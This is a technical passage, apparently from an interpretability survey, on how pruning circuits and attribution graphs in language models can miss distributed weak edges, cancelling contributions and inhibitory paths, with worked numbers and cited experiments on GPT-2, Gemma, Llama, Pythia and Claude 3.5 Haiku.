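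Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics among the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for "36+59=". One path determines the last digit, while two others estimate the sum with low and moderate precision. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit did not change. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, which is harder to explain. Suppressing the low-precision features for both numbers disrupted the estimate of the sum's size but not the last-digit path. A graph that kept only the last-digit path would correctly suggest that the model looks up 6 + 9 and gets an answer ending in 5, but it would not explain why the answer is 95 rather than 85.

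There is a mathematical reason why one strong feature can't do the whole job in a single step. Before the activation threshold applies, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives the sum of a term for each number. Writing f for this input,

f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the totals for those two problems add up to more than twice the threshold. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same amount, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. A feature that detects "the sum is 5" in this way would therefore also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs intermediate features that each cover some combinations of inputs, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues report that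 almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

Addition is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, when Ameisen and colleagues labelled features using only ordinary text, they thought a feature for 6 + 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Groupings based on such labels are likely to be less reliable for vaguer concepts.

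### Weak parts and broken chains

Recent experiments suggest that parts with no measurable effect on their own can still matter together. Chen and colleagues compared ways of selecting transcoder features in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Each method kept a fixed number of features per prompt, and the researchers measured the KL divergence between the restricted model's output and the original's.

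One of the methods scored features by ablating them one at a time, much as ACDC does with edges. Ablating a single feature often had no effect at all. On average, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy and to compensation by other features. Another method used a gradient to estimate each feature's effect. The table gives the average KL divergence for both methods, where lower is better:

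| Features kept | Llama, single ablations | Llama, gradient | Gemma, single ablations | Gemma, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

In Gemma, fewer than 200 features on average have any individual effect, so choosing 200 by ablation presumably keeps all of them on a typical prompt. The divergence is still 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the same number of features chosen by gradient. The gradient method therefore seems to find features that have no measurable effect alone but matter in combination.

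Chen and colleagues also tested pairs of features for interactions. If M is the performance that a set of features recovers, the synergy between features b and c is

M(b, c) − M(b) − M(c)

The synergy between two features is zero if their effects add up, positive if their combined effect is larger than the sum, and negative if their effects overlap. One feature in Llama, which responds to tokens starting with J, fell just below the cut-off. Its synergy was about +0.16 with a later feature for given names and −0.38 with a feature for the name "Jacob", which suggests that the J and "Jacob" features are partly redundant.

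Promoting near-miss features with positive synergy reduced the divergence at 50 features from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. These gains are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6, and they disappeared by 200 features. Testing pairs can also miss a distributed contribution entirely. In the example with 203 inputs, no two edges add up to 5, so if M measures only whether the feature is active, every pair has zero synergy.

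Other results from the same experiments suggest that much of the effect is concentrated in relatively few features. It took about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the best 100. This comparison shows that importance is very uneven, but it doesn't rule out a combined effect from the remaining features, so it doesn't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant. Increasing the gradient selection from 100 to 200 features still reduced the divergence by about 25% in Llama and 30% in Gemma. Even with 200 features, the circuits recovered on average only 43% of the original model's preference for the right name in Llama and 55% in Gemma. Some of this shortfall may come from transcoder errors rather than deleted features.

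A small pruned graph can also fail for reasons other than a long tail of small contributions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its task, the model is given five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must produce the target. In the larger models, circuits made of the edges with the highest gradient scores mostly failed at this task, while ACDC's circuits of the same size worked. The gradient-based circuits therefore failed because they contained the wrong edges, not because they had too few.

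To recover half of the full model's accuracy, the gradient method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC, which in the larger models meant 14–27% of all edges. This is partly because the method ranks each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect. If it keeps an edge into an attention head but deletes the edges out of that head, the kept edge can't affect the output. An edge with a low score can therefore be necessary because it completes a path to the output, even if no large group of small edges is involved.

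ACDC's circuits are also hard to read. The circuits used to set its thresholds had 3,444 edges in the 410-million-parameter model and 2,097 in the largest one. Runs on different samples of words produced different sets of edges with similar performance, so some edges that a circuit leaves out could probably replace edges that it keeps.

### Smaller circuits through retraining

If a behaviour depends on many weak edges, one option is to change the model so that it needs fewer. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this by alternating between pruning and training. Each round cuts up to 30% of the edges, starting with the weakest by gradient score. It then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. The procedure accepts a cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points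 and the model remains nearly as good at predicting other text.

Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had fewer edges in 30 of 32 cases than those the best published gradient method found in the unmodified model. The average reduction was a factor of 8.1. Without training, the same search produced larger circuits than the full procedure in 29 of 32 cases, so the reduction came mostly from changing the weights. Some of it may still reflect the weakness of gradient ranking, which needed many extra edges in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

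Senthil Kumar also measured how widely the edge scores were spread, using the participation ratio, which is an effective number of edges that carry the attribution. A common formula is

(Σ|s|)² / Σs²

where s stands for the score of each edge. If ten edges have equal scores and all others have zero, the ratio is 10. For the feature with 203 inputs, it is 49/3.08, or about 16. This is far below the 133 edges needed to reach 80% of the input, because squaring gives the large edges most of the weight. A low participation ratio is therefore compatible with a long tail that supplies more than half of the total.

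Training the adapter without pruning left the participation ratio almost unchanged, at a median of 0.99 times its starting value. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced it to 0.76 times that value in 23 of 32 cases, but the circuits found afterwards were still 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones. Concentrating a behaviour in a few edges seems to require pruning and training together.

In condensed circuits with at most eight edges, removing any single edge lowered accuracy by at least five points. In circuits of matching accuracy from the unmodified models, the median share of edges whose removal had this effect was 0%. This could be because the unmodified models spread the behaviour over many weak edges, or because many of their edges were redundant.

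However, the small circuits describe the adapted models. Some evidence suggests that these stay close to the originals. A condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and its edges usually also appeared in the larger circuit found in the original. But the training matches outputs without requiring the model to compute them in the same way. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the condensed circuit has 24 attention heads, while a circuit of matching accuracy in the unmodified model needed 61. A retrained GPT-2 can therefore do the task with 24 heads, but other heads may still contribute in the original model.

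## Opposite signs that cancel within one score

Many of the scores that pruning rules compare are sums. If the terms of a sum have opposite signs, the score can be close to zero even when each term is large. Ranking by absolute value does not help, because the rule takes the absolute value only after the terms have cancelled.

Four kinds of sum are common. A node's score adds up the contributions along all paths from the node to the output. An edge's score often adds up contributions across token positions, and a score for a whole task adds them up across many prompts. Even a single edge in an attribution graph combines the contributions from every direct route between two features.

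### Direct and indirect paths from one node

Suppose neuron X directly raises the output by 3.0. A later layer also takes X's activation as input and lowers the output by 2.8, so X's total effect is +0.2. Neuron Y has only a direct path, with an effect of +0.5. Pruning every neuron whose total effect is smaller than 0.3 in magnitude keeps Y and removes X, although X's direct effect is six times as large.

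If these numbers are exact, the ranking correctly reflects the effect of ablating X alone, which changes the output by only 0.2. But without X, the graph can't explain what the later layer does. If researchers stop that layer from responding to X, the output rises by 2.8, and nothing left in the graph accounts for the rise.

Gradient estimates add a second problem because their errors scale with the cancelling parts rather than their total. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 7%, it gives −2.996 instead of −2.8, and X's score falls to 0.004, a fiftieth of its true effect. The same 7% error would move Y's score by only 0.035.

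Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such errors by comparing attribution patching with real ablations in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. One of their tests used a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, with replacement values from a similar prompt about Beijing. In the largest model, a few neurons had large measured effects but very low estimated ones. To see whether cancellation was responsible, they computed the direct-effect ratio:

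direct-effect ratio = |direct effect| / |total effect|

For X, the ratio is 3.0/0.2 = 15. A ratio far above 1 means that the indirect paths offset most of the direct effect, or more than all of it. Two of the three worst misses were neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. If the total kept the sign of the direct effect, the indirect paths offset about 81% of it in the first neuron and 92% in the second. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio was 0, which can't show whether its indirect paths cancelled each other. Three neurons on one prompt are enough to show that the problem occurs, but too few to tell how common it is.

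GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues' remedy for this cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value, so the estimate excludes every path through that layer. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, dividing by the number of layers minus one because the run that drops the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

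In a ten-layer model, one run drops X's own layer and gives 0, one drops the later layer that opposes X and gives 3.0, and the other eight give the faulty estimate of 0.004. X's score is (3.0 + 8 × 0.004)/9, or about 0.34, which is above the cut-off of 0.3, so X is kept. Y's score stays at 0.5. In a forty-layer model, X would score only about 0.08, because the one informative run is averaged with more uninformative ones. X would still move up the ranking, since 0.08 is twenty times the original estimate, but a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would delete it.

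GradDrop needs L backward passes for a model with L layers, or (L + 1)/2 if intermediate results are reused. It greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons on the Barcelona prompt. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from a separate correction for attention weights close to 0 or 1, where the gradient is close to zero. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because a node whose paths cancel on one prompt often behaves differently on another. They recommend it for single prompts and consider plain attribution patching sufficient for neurons on larger sets of prompts.

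They left GradDrop out of their recommended method for scoring edges because it takes a lot of compute and a graph of edges can show the opposing paths separately. In the example, X would have one edge to the output and another to the later layer. Influence in an attribution graph also avoids this cancellation because it adds the absolute strengths of paths through different nodes, but it can't recover terms that have already cancelled within an edge.

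### Token positions

Edge attribution patching usually gives each edge one score for the whole prompt. The same two components can interact at every token, so this score is a sum over positions. An edge might contribute +2.0 at the position of a name and −1.9 at the end of the prompt. Its score would then be 0.1, so it would rank below an edge that contributes 0.3 at a single position.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. For one ranking, they added the absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For the other, they added the signed scores over the positions of each prompt and took absolute values only when combining prompts. Any difference between the two therefore comes from cancellation between positions. As a control, they ranked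 the edges on three different samples of prompts, adding scores the same way each time, which shows how much the ranking varies by chance.

| Share of edges kept | Edges that differ between the two rankings | Edges that differ in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

If the graph has the 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues counted for this model, the top 1% contains about 320, and switching methods replaces about 55 of them. The rankings differ most at the top of the list, which is the part that aggressive pruning keeps. But the table doesn't show which ranking is better. An edge that moves up when one ignores signs may matter at two positions, or its effects may cancel in the output, so that removing it everywhere would change nothing.

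Adding absolute values also biases the ranking toward edges with small scores at many positions. An edge with a score of 0.05 at each of twenty positions gets a total of 1.0 and outranks an edge with 0.8 at one position. When Haklay and colleagues compared this total with a score based on each edge's largest absolute value at any position, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control. In their view, the total overestimates widely spread edges. But twenty small effects in the same direction can be a real distributed contribution, which a score based only on the largest value would understate.

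Their remedy is to score each edge separately at each position. This requires new edges for attention, which moves information between positions. For each head, the method replaces one query, key or value vector with the corresponding vector from another input, recomputes the head's output at the receiving position, and multiplies the change by the gradient. A circuit can then include an edge at the position of the name and leave it out elsewhere.

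On the task of completing a year with a later one, the position-aware circuits matched the full model about as well as ordinary circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Undoing cancellation may account for only part of this gain, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one. Separating positions would therefore make circuits smaller even if no scores cancelled.

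Keeping positions apart is harder when prompts have different lengths, because the fifth token of one prompt may have no counterpart in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and match spans across prompts. But they add the signed scores within each span, so opposite signs can still cancel there. For the year task, people put the first two digits of the starting year and the last two in separate spans, while a language model working without information about important tokens put all four in one. Small circuits found using the single span matched the model being studied less well. This could be because scores for different digits cancelled, or because these circuits had to include edges at all four digits.

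*DifFRACT* has a similar problem with images. The model it studies represents an image as 1,024 patches, and a graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes. To make the graph readable, the method merges all copies of a feature into one node and adds their signed contributions. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that a feature gets a small edge if it contributes positively to the target in one place and negatively in another. Because pruning comes after merging, such a feature can disappear from the final graph.

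The method has two partial safeguards. It searches for important features before merging, so a feature whose contributions cancel can still enter the graph and have its own inputs traced before the merged edge becomes small. It also stores a map of where each merged feature is active. This shows that the feature fired in the sky and on a house, for instance, but not that it helped in one place and hurt in the other. *DifFRACT* reports that cancellation did not appear to be the limiting factor for the features it analysed, but gives no measurement of how often contributions cancelled. Its check that contributions add up to the target's input can't detect the problem, since merging leaves the total unchanged.

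Language-model attribution graphs like those Ameisen and colleagues build have a separate node for a feature at each token, so computing the edges doesn't cause this loss. Researchers could still cause it later by merging those nodes and adding their signed edges.

### Prompts in a dataset

To find a circuit for a task rather than a single prompt, researchers combine scores over a dataset. If a head raises the logit of the correct name by 1.0 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 0.9 on 60 others, its average effect is +0.05. The head looks unimportant, although it has a large effect on every prompt.

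Kramár and colleagues defined a cancellation ratio for this case. If I is the effect of ablating a node on one prompt, the ratio is

1 − |ΣI| / Σ|I|

where the sums run over prompts. The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the head in the example, it is 1 − 6/114, or about 0.95. They calculated the ratio for nodes in several models on 120 prompt pairs for indirect object identification and concluded that cancellation across prompts is frequent. They did not test how many important nodes a signed average would miss.

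Their estimates therefore average absolute values, which gives the head a score of 0.95 instead of 0.05. Taking absolute values is easier to justify across prompts than across paths or positions, because effects on different prompts cancel only when the researcher averages them. Opposing paths combine within a single run of the model, and the output depends on their sum.

The two averages measure different things. The signed average estimates how much the model's average performance would change without the head, and here that change really is close to zero. The paper's formal definition of a node's contribution also averages before taking the absolute value, so its estimates can exceed the quantity they are meant to approximate. A researcher who wants to know what the model does on individual prompts would need the unsigned average or, better, separate circuits for the prompts where the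 head helps and where it hurts.

Taking absolute values also makes noise look like importance. If a node has no effect on any prompt but each estimate is off by about 0.1 in a random direction, the signed average over 120 prompts will typically be about 0.01. The average of the absolute values stays near 0.1 regardless of the number of prompts. With thousands of irrelevant nodes, this could rank some of them above nodes with small but consistent effects.

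Scoring positions separately doesn't prevent cancellation across prompts. Haklay and colleagues' formula for prompts of different lengths takes a signed average over the dataset, so an edge with separate scores for each span can still lose most of its score when its contributions have opposite signs on different prompts.

### Routes inside a single edge

An attribution graph for one prompt does not sum over a dataset, and it usually keeps positions separate. But each edge still sums the contributions of paths through different attention heads and from the different layers the source feature writes to.

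Suppose a feature at an early token affects a feature at the last token through two attention heads. One head contributes +1.5 and the other −1.4, so the edge between the features is 0.1. Contributions can also cancel when a feature writes to several layers. If its outputs to four layers contribute +1.2, +0.5, −0.9 and −0.7 to the same target, the edge is again 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues' influence calculation takes absolute values only after the contributions to each edge are summed, so both connections count as weak.

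Unlike the gradient estimate for neuron X, the value of 0.1 is exact as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed, so the target feature receives only 0.1 from the source on this prompt. But the graph may generalise poorly to other prompts. On a similar prompt, the second head might attend half as strongly to the early token. Its contribution would shrink to −0.7, and the edge would grow to 0.8. The graph for the original prompt would not show that a change in one head's attention could turn a negligible edge into a strong one.

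Because the frozen model is linear, researchers could in principle split an edge exactly into its routes. Splitting it by the layers that the source writes to is easy, since there are at most a few dozen. Splitting it by attention routes is much harder. If ten attention layers of twelve heads each lie between two features, a route can use one head or none at each layer. That gives 13 options per layer and about 140 billion routes, not counting the different tokens a route can pass through.

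### Interventions on single paths

Researchers can also separate opposing terms by intervening on one path at a time. Ordinary edge patching can't do this. It changes the input that one component receives from another and reruns the rest of the model, so the change spreads along every path that continues from there, and the measured effect is again a sum.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), block this spread. Take a path from component a through b to the output. Their method removes a's contribution from b's input and reruns only b. It then passes the change in b's output directly to the end of the model, while every other component keeps its original value. For a component b that receives input x and computes the function f, a change Δ in its input produces the change

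f(x + Δ) − f(x)

and a longer path repeats this step at each component. Applied to neuron X, the method would measure the direct path and the path through the later layer separately, giving +3.0 and −2.8 instead of 0.2. Because it reruns each component, it doesn't rely on gradients and avoids the error that reduced X's estimate to 0.004.

Cancellation can make strong paths hard to find. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its score reaches a threshold. They assume that no extension contributes more than the partial path does, which is false when contributions cancel. If b receives +2.0 from one component and −1.9 from another and passes both on to the output, the partial path from b scores only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the search would stop at b without measuring either of the two strong paths.

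The results also depend heavily on the model. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the search found 97.5% of the nodes in a circuit drawn by human researchers, but only 47.6% of its edges. One benchmark measures the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the model's, so lower scores are better. On this benchmark, the version of the search that takes replacement values from another prompt scored 0.02, the same as direct edge patching. In a Qwen-2.5 model, it scored 0.57, which is better than randomly chosen edges (0.72) but worse than edge attribution patching (0.15). Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model.

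The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they also had to add each edge's path scores back together. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the main advantage of keeping paths separate. For now, the method seems more useful for examining a few suspicious nodes than for building a whole circuit.

### Taking absolute values before adding

The simplest remedy for all four sums is to take absolute values first. Consider what this does to X and Y, and to a neuron Z whose direct effect a later layer cancels completely:

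| Neuron | Terms | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3.0, −2.8 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Y | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | +3.0, −3.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

The unsigned sum recovers X but also ranks Z first, even though removing Z would leave the output unchanged. Cases like Z are plausible, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. GradDrop has a milder version of the same fault. In the ten-layer model, it gives Z a score of 0.33, above the cut-off of 0.3. Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop will seldom inflate a score more than about threefold, because that would take a lot of cancellation, but they did not measure how often it gives high scores to neurons with little effect.

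They were less concerned about such mistakes because they intended to ablate each highly ranked node afterwards. This check works well against errors in the estimate. If the gradient gives X a score of 0.004, GradDrop can bring X onto the list, and ablation will reveal its true effect of 0.2. But ablation can't justify keeping X ahead of Y, because it measures the same total that made X look weak. It gives 0.2 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z, so a cut-off of 0.3 would again delete X.

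A better option is to keep both the net and the gross total, at least for positions and prompts, where researchers compute the separate terms anyway. They could rank components by the net total and use a cancellation ratio to mark those that need a closer look. The ratio is 0.97 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. Researchers could then measure the separate paths of X and Z without doing so for every component.

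## Inhibitory paths missing from the graph

Even when every edge is scored accurately, a pruned graph can show what promotes an output and omit what opposes it. Suppose one feature promotes an output with an edge of +10, while ninety others oppose it with edges of −0.1 each. The inhibitory edges add up to −9, for a net total of +1. Pruning every edge with a magnitude below 0.5 removes all ninety of them, so the graph shows a total of +10.

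A reader of this graph would overestimate the net effect tenfold and wouldn't see how easily its sign could change. If the inhibition were 12% stronger, it would total −10.08 and make the net effect negative. If the large edge were half as strong, the graph would show a net effect of +5, but the true net effect would be −4.

Inhibition can go missing for three reasons:

- It is spread more thinly than the excitation, as in this example.
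- The selection rule favours positive edges, so even strong inhibition disappears.
- It has switched a feature off completely. Inactive features have no node in the graph, so the edges that suppressed them don't appear either.

Keeping more edges reduces the error only slowly when the inhibition is spread thinly. The gross total in the example is 19, so a cumulative rule of 80% keeps the large edge and 52 of the small ones, and the graph shows a net total of +4.8. To get within 0.5 of the true value, a graph would need at least 85 of the 90 small edges. If the signs were reversed, the same rules would show strong inhibition and hide the excitation that almost balances it.

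### Selection rules that favour positive edges

Setting negative weights to zero before ranking removes even strong inhibitory edges, such as the −5 in the earlier example of +6, −5 and +1, whatever the threshold. It also removes some paths that increase the output. A feature that inhibits an inhibitor has a positive effect overall, but both edges on its path are negative, so the path gets a strength of zero.

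The choice of performance measure can also cause inhibitory edges to be pruned. ACDC normally uses KL divergence, which grows when the output moves away from the full model's in either direction. If researchers instead require only that the model's preference for the right answer doesn't fall, deleting an inhibitory edge always passes, because it raises that preference. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC did worse at recovering the known circuit for indirect object identification when it optimised the difference between the two names' logits. Lost inhibition is one possible reason, since that circuit includes heads that oppose the right answer.

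KL divergence doesn't fully protect inhibitory edges either, because ACDC measures each deletion against the current circuit. Suppose ACDC has already deleted an edge of +0.3, which lowered the output from 3.5 to 3.2. Deleting an edge of −0.3 then restores the output to 3.5. This reduces the divergence, so ACDC removes the edge at any threshold.

The clearest measurements of how sign affects edge selection come from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which evaluates circuits of many sizes by faithfulness, here the circuit's performance relative to the full model's. MIB has two measures:

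- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and a constant value of 1, so lower is better.

A circuit containing only the +10 edge would perform ten times as well as the full model, so it would score very well on the performance ratio and very poorly on the distance. MIB's standard procedure therefore ranks edges by signed score for the performance ratio and by absolute score for the distance. With signed ranking, circuits for indirect object identification had a performance ratio of 2.49 in GPT-2 Small and 5.62 in Gemma 2 2B. If circuit size is measured as a share of the whole model, this ratio, which is an area under a curve, can exceed 1 only if some circuits outperform the full model.

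One might expect ranking by absolute score to give the best match to the full model, but Nikankin, Arad and colleagues observed that it can select too many negative edges. Their remedy fills a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute value. They chose the share separately for each model and task on validation data. For the final test, they combined it with an optimiser that selects all the edges together instead of one by one. The table gives the circuit-model distance:

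| Model and task | Validation, absolute ranking | Validation, positive share | Test, absolute ranking | Test, positive share and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Qwen 2.5, indirect object | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 2, indirect object | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
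| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

On the test data, the distance fell by 1–5% in four cases and rose by 3% and 16% in the other two. The positive share nearly halved the distance for GPT-2 on validation data, but increased it in three of the other five cases. These results suggest that the right balance of signs depends on the model and the task, and that ranking by absolute value doesn't reliably produce it. They don't support a general preference for positive edges.

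The sign of an edge's score can also be unstable. When Nikankin, Arad and colleagues calculated scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. The share was 6.5% for Qwen on multiple-choice questions. When they kept only edges whose average score was clearly above or below zero, the performance ratio on validation data improved in all six cases. But the circuit-model distance for indirect object identification increased from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2 and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen. The filter may have removed many weak edges, including inhibitory ones that the circuit needed to match the model.

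### Attention heads that oppose the right answer

Researchers found strong inhibition in language models before they built attribution graphs. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object. The researchers replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name, but for heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), it greatly increased that preference.

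The three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to a name and raise its logit. The other two, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their logits. To test whether this happens generally, the researchers fed names directly through each head's output weights and reversed the sign of the result. For the negative heads, the name was among the five highest logits in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer greatly increases the training loss.

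*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more specific role for head 10.7, which the title names. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. The researchers sampled cases from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fit this description. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the output distribution across ordinary text. The head improves the model's predictions overall, although it opposes the right answer in the task about names.

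These two heads have large effects, so ranking by absolute value would probably keep them. But McDougall and colleagues warn that methods looking only for components that help with a task may ignore these heads and so fail to explain the model's behaviour.

Leaving out the negative heads also makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the output and a negative head subtracts 1.0 in response to them. Ablating the name movers also removes this subtraction, so the output falls by 2.0, not 3.0. If the graph omitted the negative head, the smaller drop would look like an error in the name movers' scores. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, later heads compensated for part of the loss, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

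Attribution graphs can also miss inhibition that works through attention. In copy suppression, a prediction draws the head's attention to an earlier occurrence of the predicted word. With attention patterns frozen, a graph could show the earlier "love" lowering its own logit, but not that the prediction of "love" triggered this. The same circuit in GPT-2 has S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. A graph with frozen attention would not show this inhibition at any pruning threshold.

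### Suppressed features with no node

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, but the reason a feature is inactive may be an essential part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him, but when the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The model has "can't answer" features that promote the apology. These are active by default because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

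Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +4 by default. For Batkin, nothing inhibits the feature, so it is active at 4. For Jordan, known-entity features contribute −6, so the total is −2 and the feature is inactive. The default graph for "Basketball" would then show features for Jordan and for sports promoting the answer, but would omit both the +4 towards an apology and the −6 that outweighed it.

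The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and looking for features active on at least one of the two. They could then add the "can't answer" features to the graph for Jordan and trace their inputs. Experiments supported the result. Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. However, activating features for unknown names on the Jordan prompt was not enough to produce a refusal, so the circuit is probably incomplete.

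Such comparisons require researchers to guess what might have been suppressed and write a prompt on which it is active. Otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, but they did not test this method.

Using weights that apply to all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because filtering out interference by how often features are active together can also remove inhibitory weights. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two will rarely be active together, so the filter will remove the weight between them.

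### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether researchers can detect inhibition by ablating one edge at a time depends on how the edges combine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several edges can act on the component that receives them:

- In an AND gate, the component has its effect only if all the edges are present.
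- In an OR gate, any one edge is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately, and the effect is greatest when all are present.

They illustrate the difference with pairs of edges in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The table gives the receiving component's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence:

| Gate | Both edges present | One edge present | Neither present |
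|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02–0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32–0.36 | 0 |

Removing one edge from the AND gate eliminates almost the entire effect, so both edges get high scores and survive pruning. Removing one edge from the OR gate changes almost nothing, so a method that scores each edge with all the others in place, such as edge attribution patching, gives both edges a score near zero and deletes them together. ACDC deletes the first edge it tests, which makes the second necessary, so it keeps the second.

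These gates describe how edges combine, whether the edges excite or inhibit, so suppression can take either form. Suppose the "can't answer" feature has a default input of +4 and receives −5 from each of two known-entity features, for a total of −6. Removing one of the two leaves −1, so the feature becomes active only if both are removed. Either edge alone keeps the feature inactive, so the two form an OR gate for suppression. A search for features that become active after one ablation would miss this one, because it takes two.

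If each edge instead contributes −2, the total is 0, and removing either edge raises it to 2, above the threshold of 1. Both edges are now needed to keep the feature inactive, as in an AND gate, so ablating them one at a time identifies both.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also use denoising, the reverse of ordinary ablation, to detect OR gates. Denoising starts from the other prompt and restores one original value. In the example, it starts from the Batkin prompt, where the "can't answer" feature is active at 4. Adding either −5 from the Jordan prompt reduces the total to −1 and switches the feature off, so each inhibitory edge has a clear effect on its own. Denoising fails for the AND gate because adding a single −2 leaves the feature active at 2.

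Edges found only in the ablation experiment count as AND, those found only in the denoising experiment as OR, and those found in both as ADDER. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that the proportions of the three types depend heavily on the search method. In circuits of 1,000 edges for indirect object identification, edge attribution patching gave 43% ADDER, 32% AND and 25% OR edges. A method that learns which edges to keep gave 61%, 22% and 17%. With ACDC, the three shares ranged from 26% to 43%, which the researchers describe as nearly equal.

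These figures are weak evidence about how common each gate is in the model. They vary with the search method and the sizes of the two circuits being compared. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges appear only in that circuit and get the wrong label. If the two are the same size, the numbers of AND and OR edges must be equal, regardless of the model's behavior. The scheme also has no category for more complicated relationships, such as an effect that occurs when exactly one of two edges is present.

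The evidence that ordinary methods miss useful edges is stronger. Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed 500-edge circuits from GPT-2 and measured how well the rest of the model still identified the indirect object. Accuracy was 61% without the circuit found by ordinary edge attribution patching, and 38% without a circuit of the same size found by adding denoising to that method. The ordinary circuit had therefore left out more of the edges that could do the task. For ACDC, the difference was only two percentage points (53% and 51%), perhaps because ACDC already keeps one edge from each OR gate.

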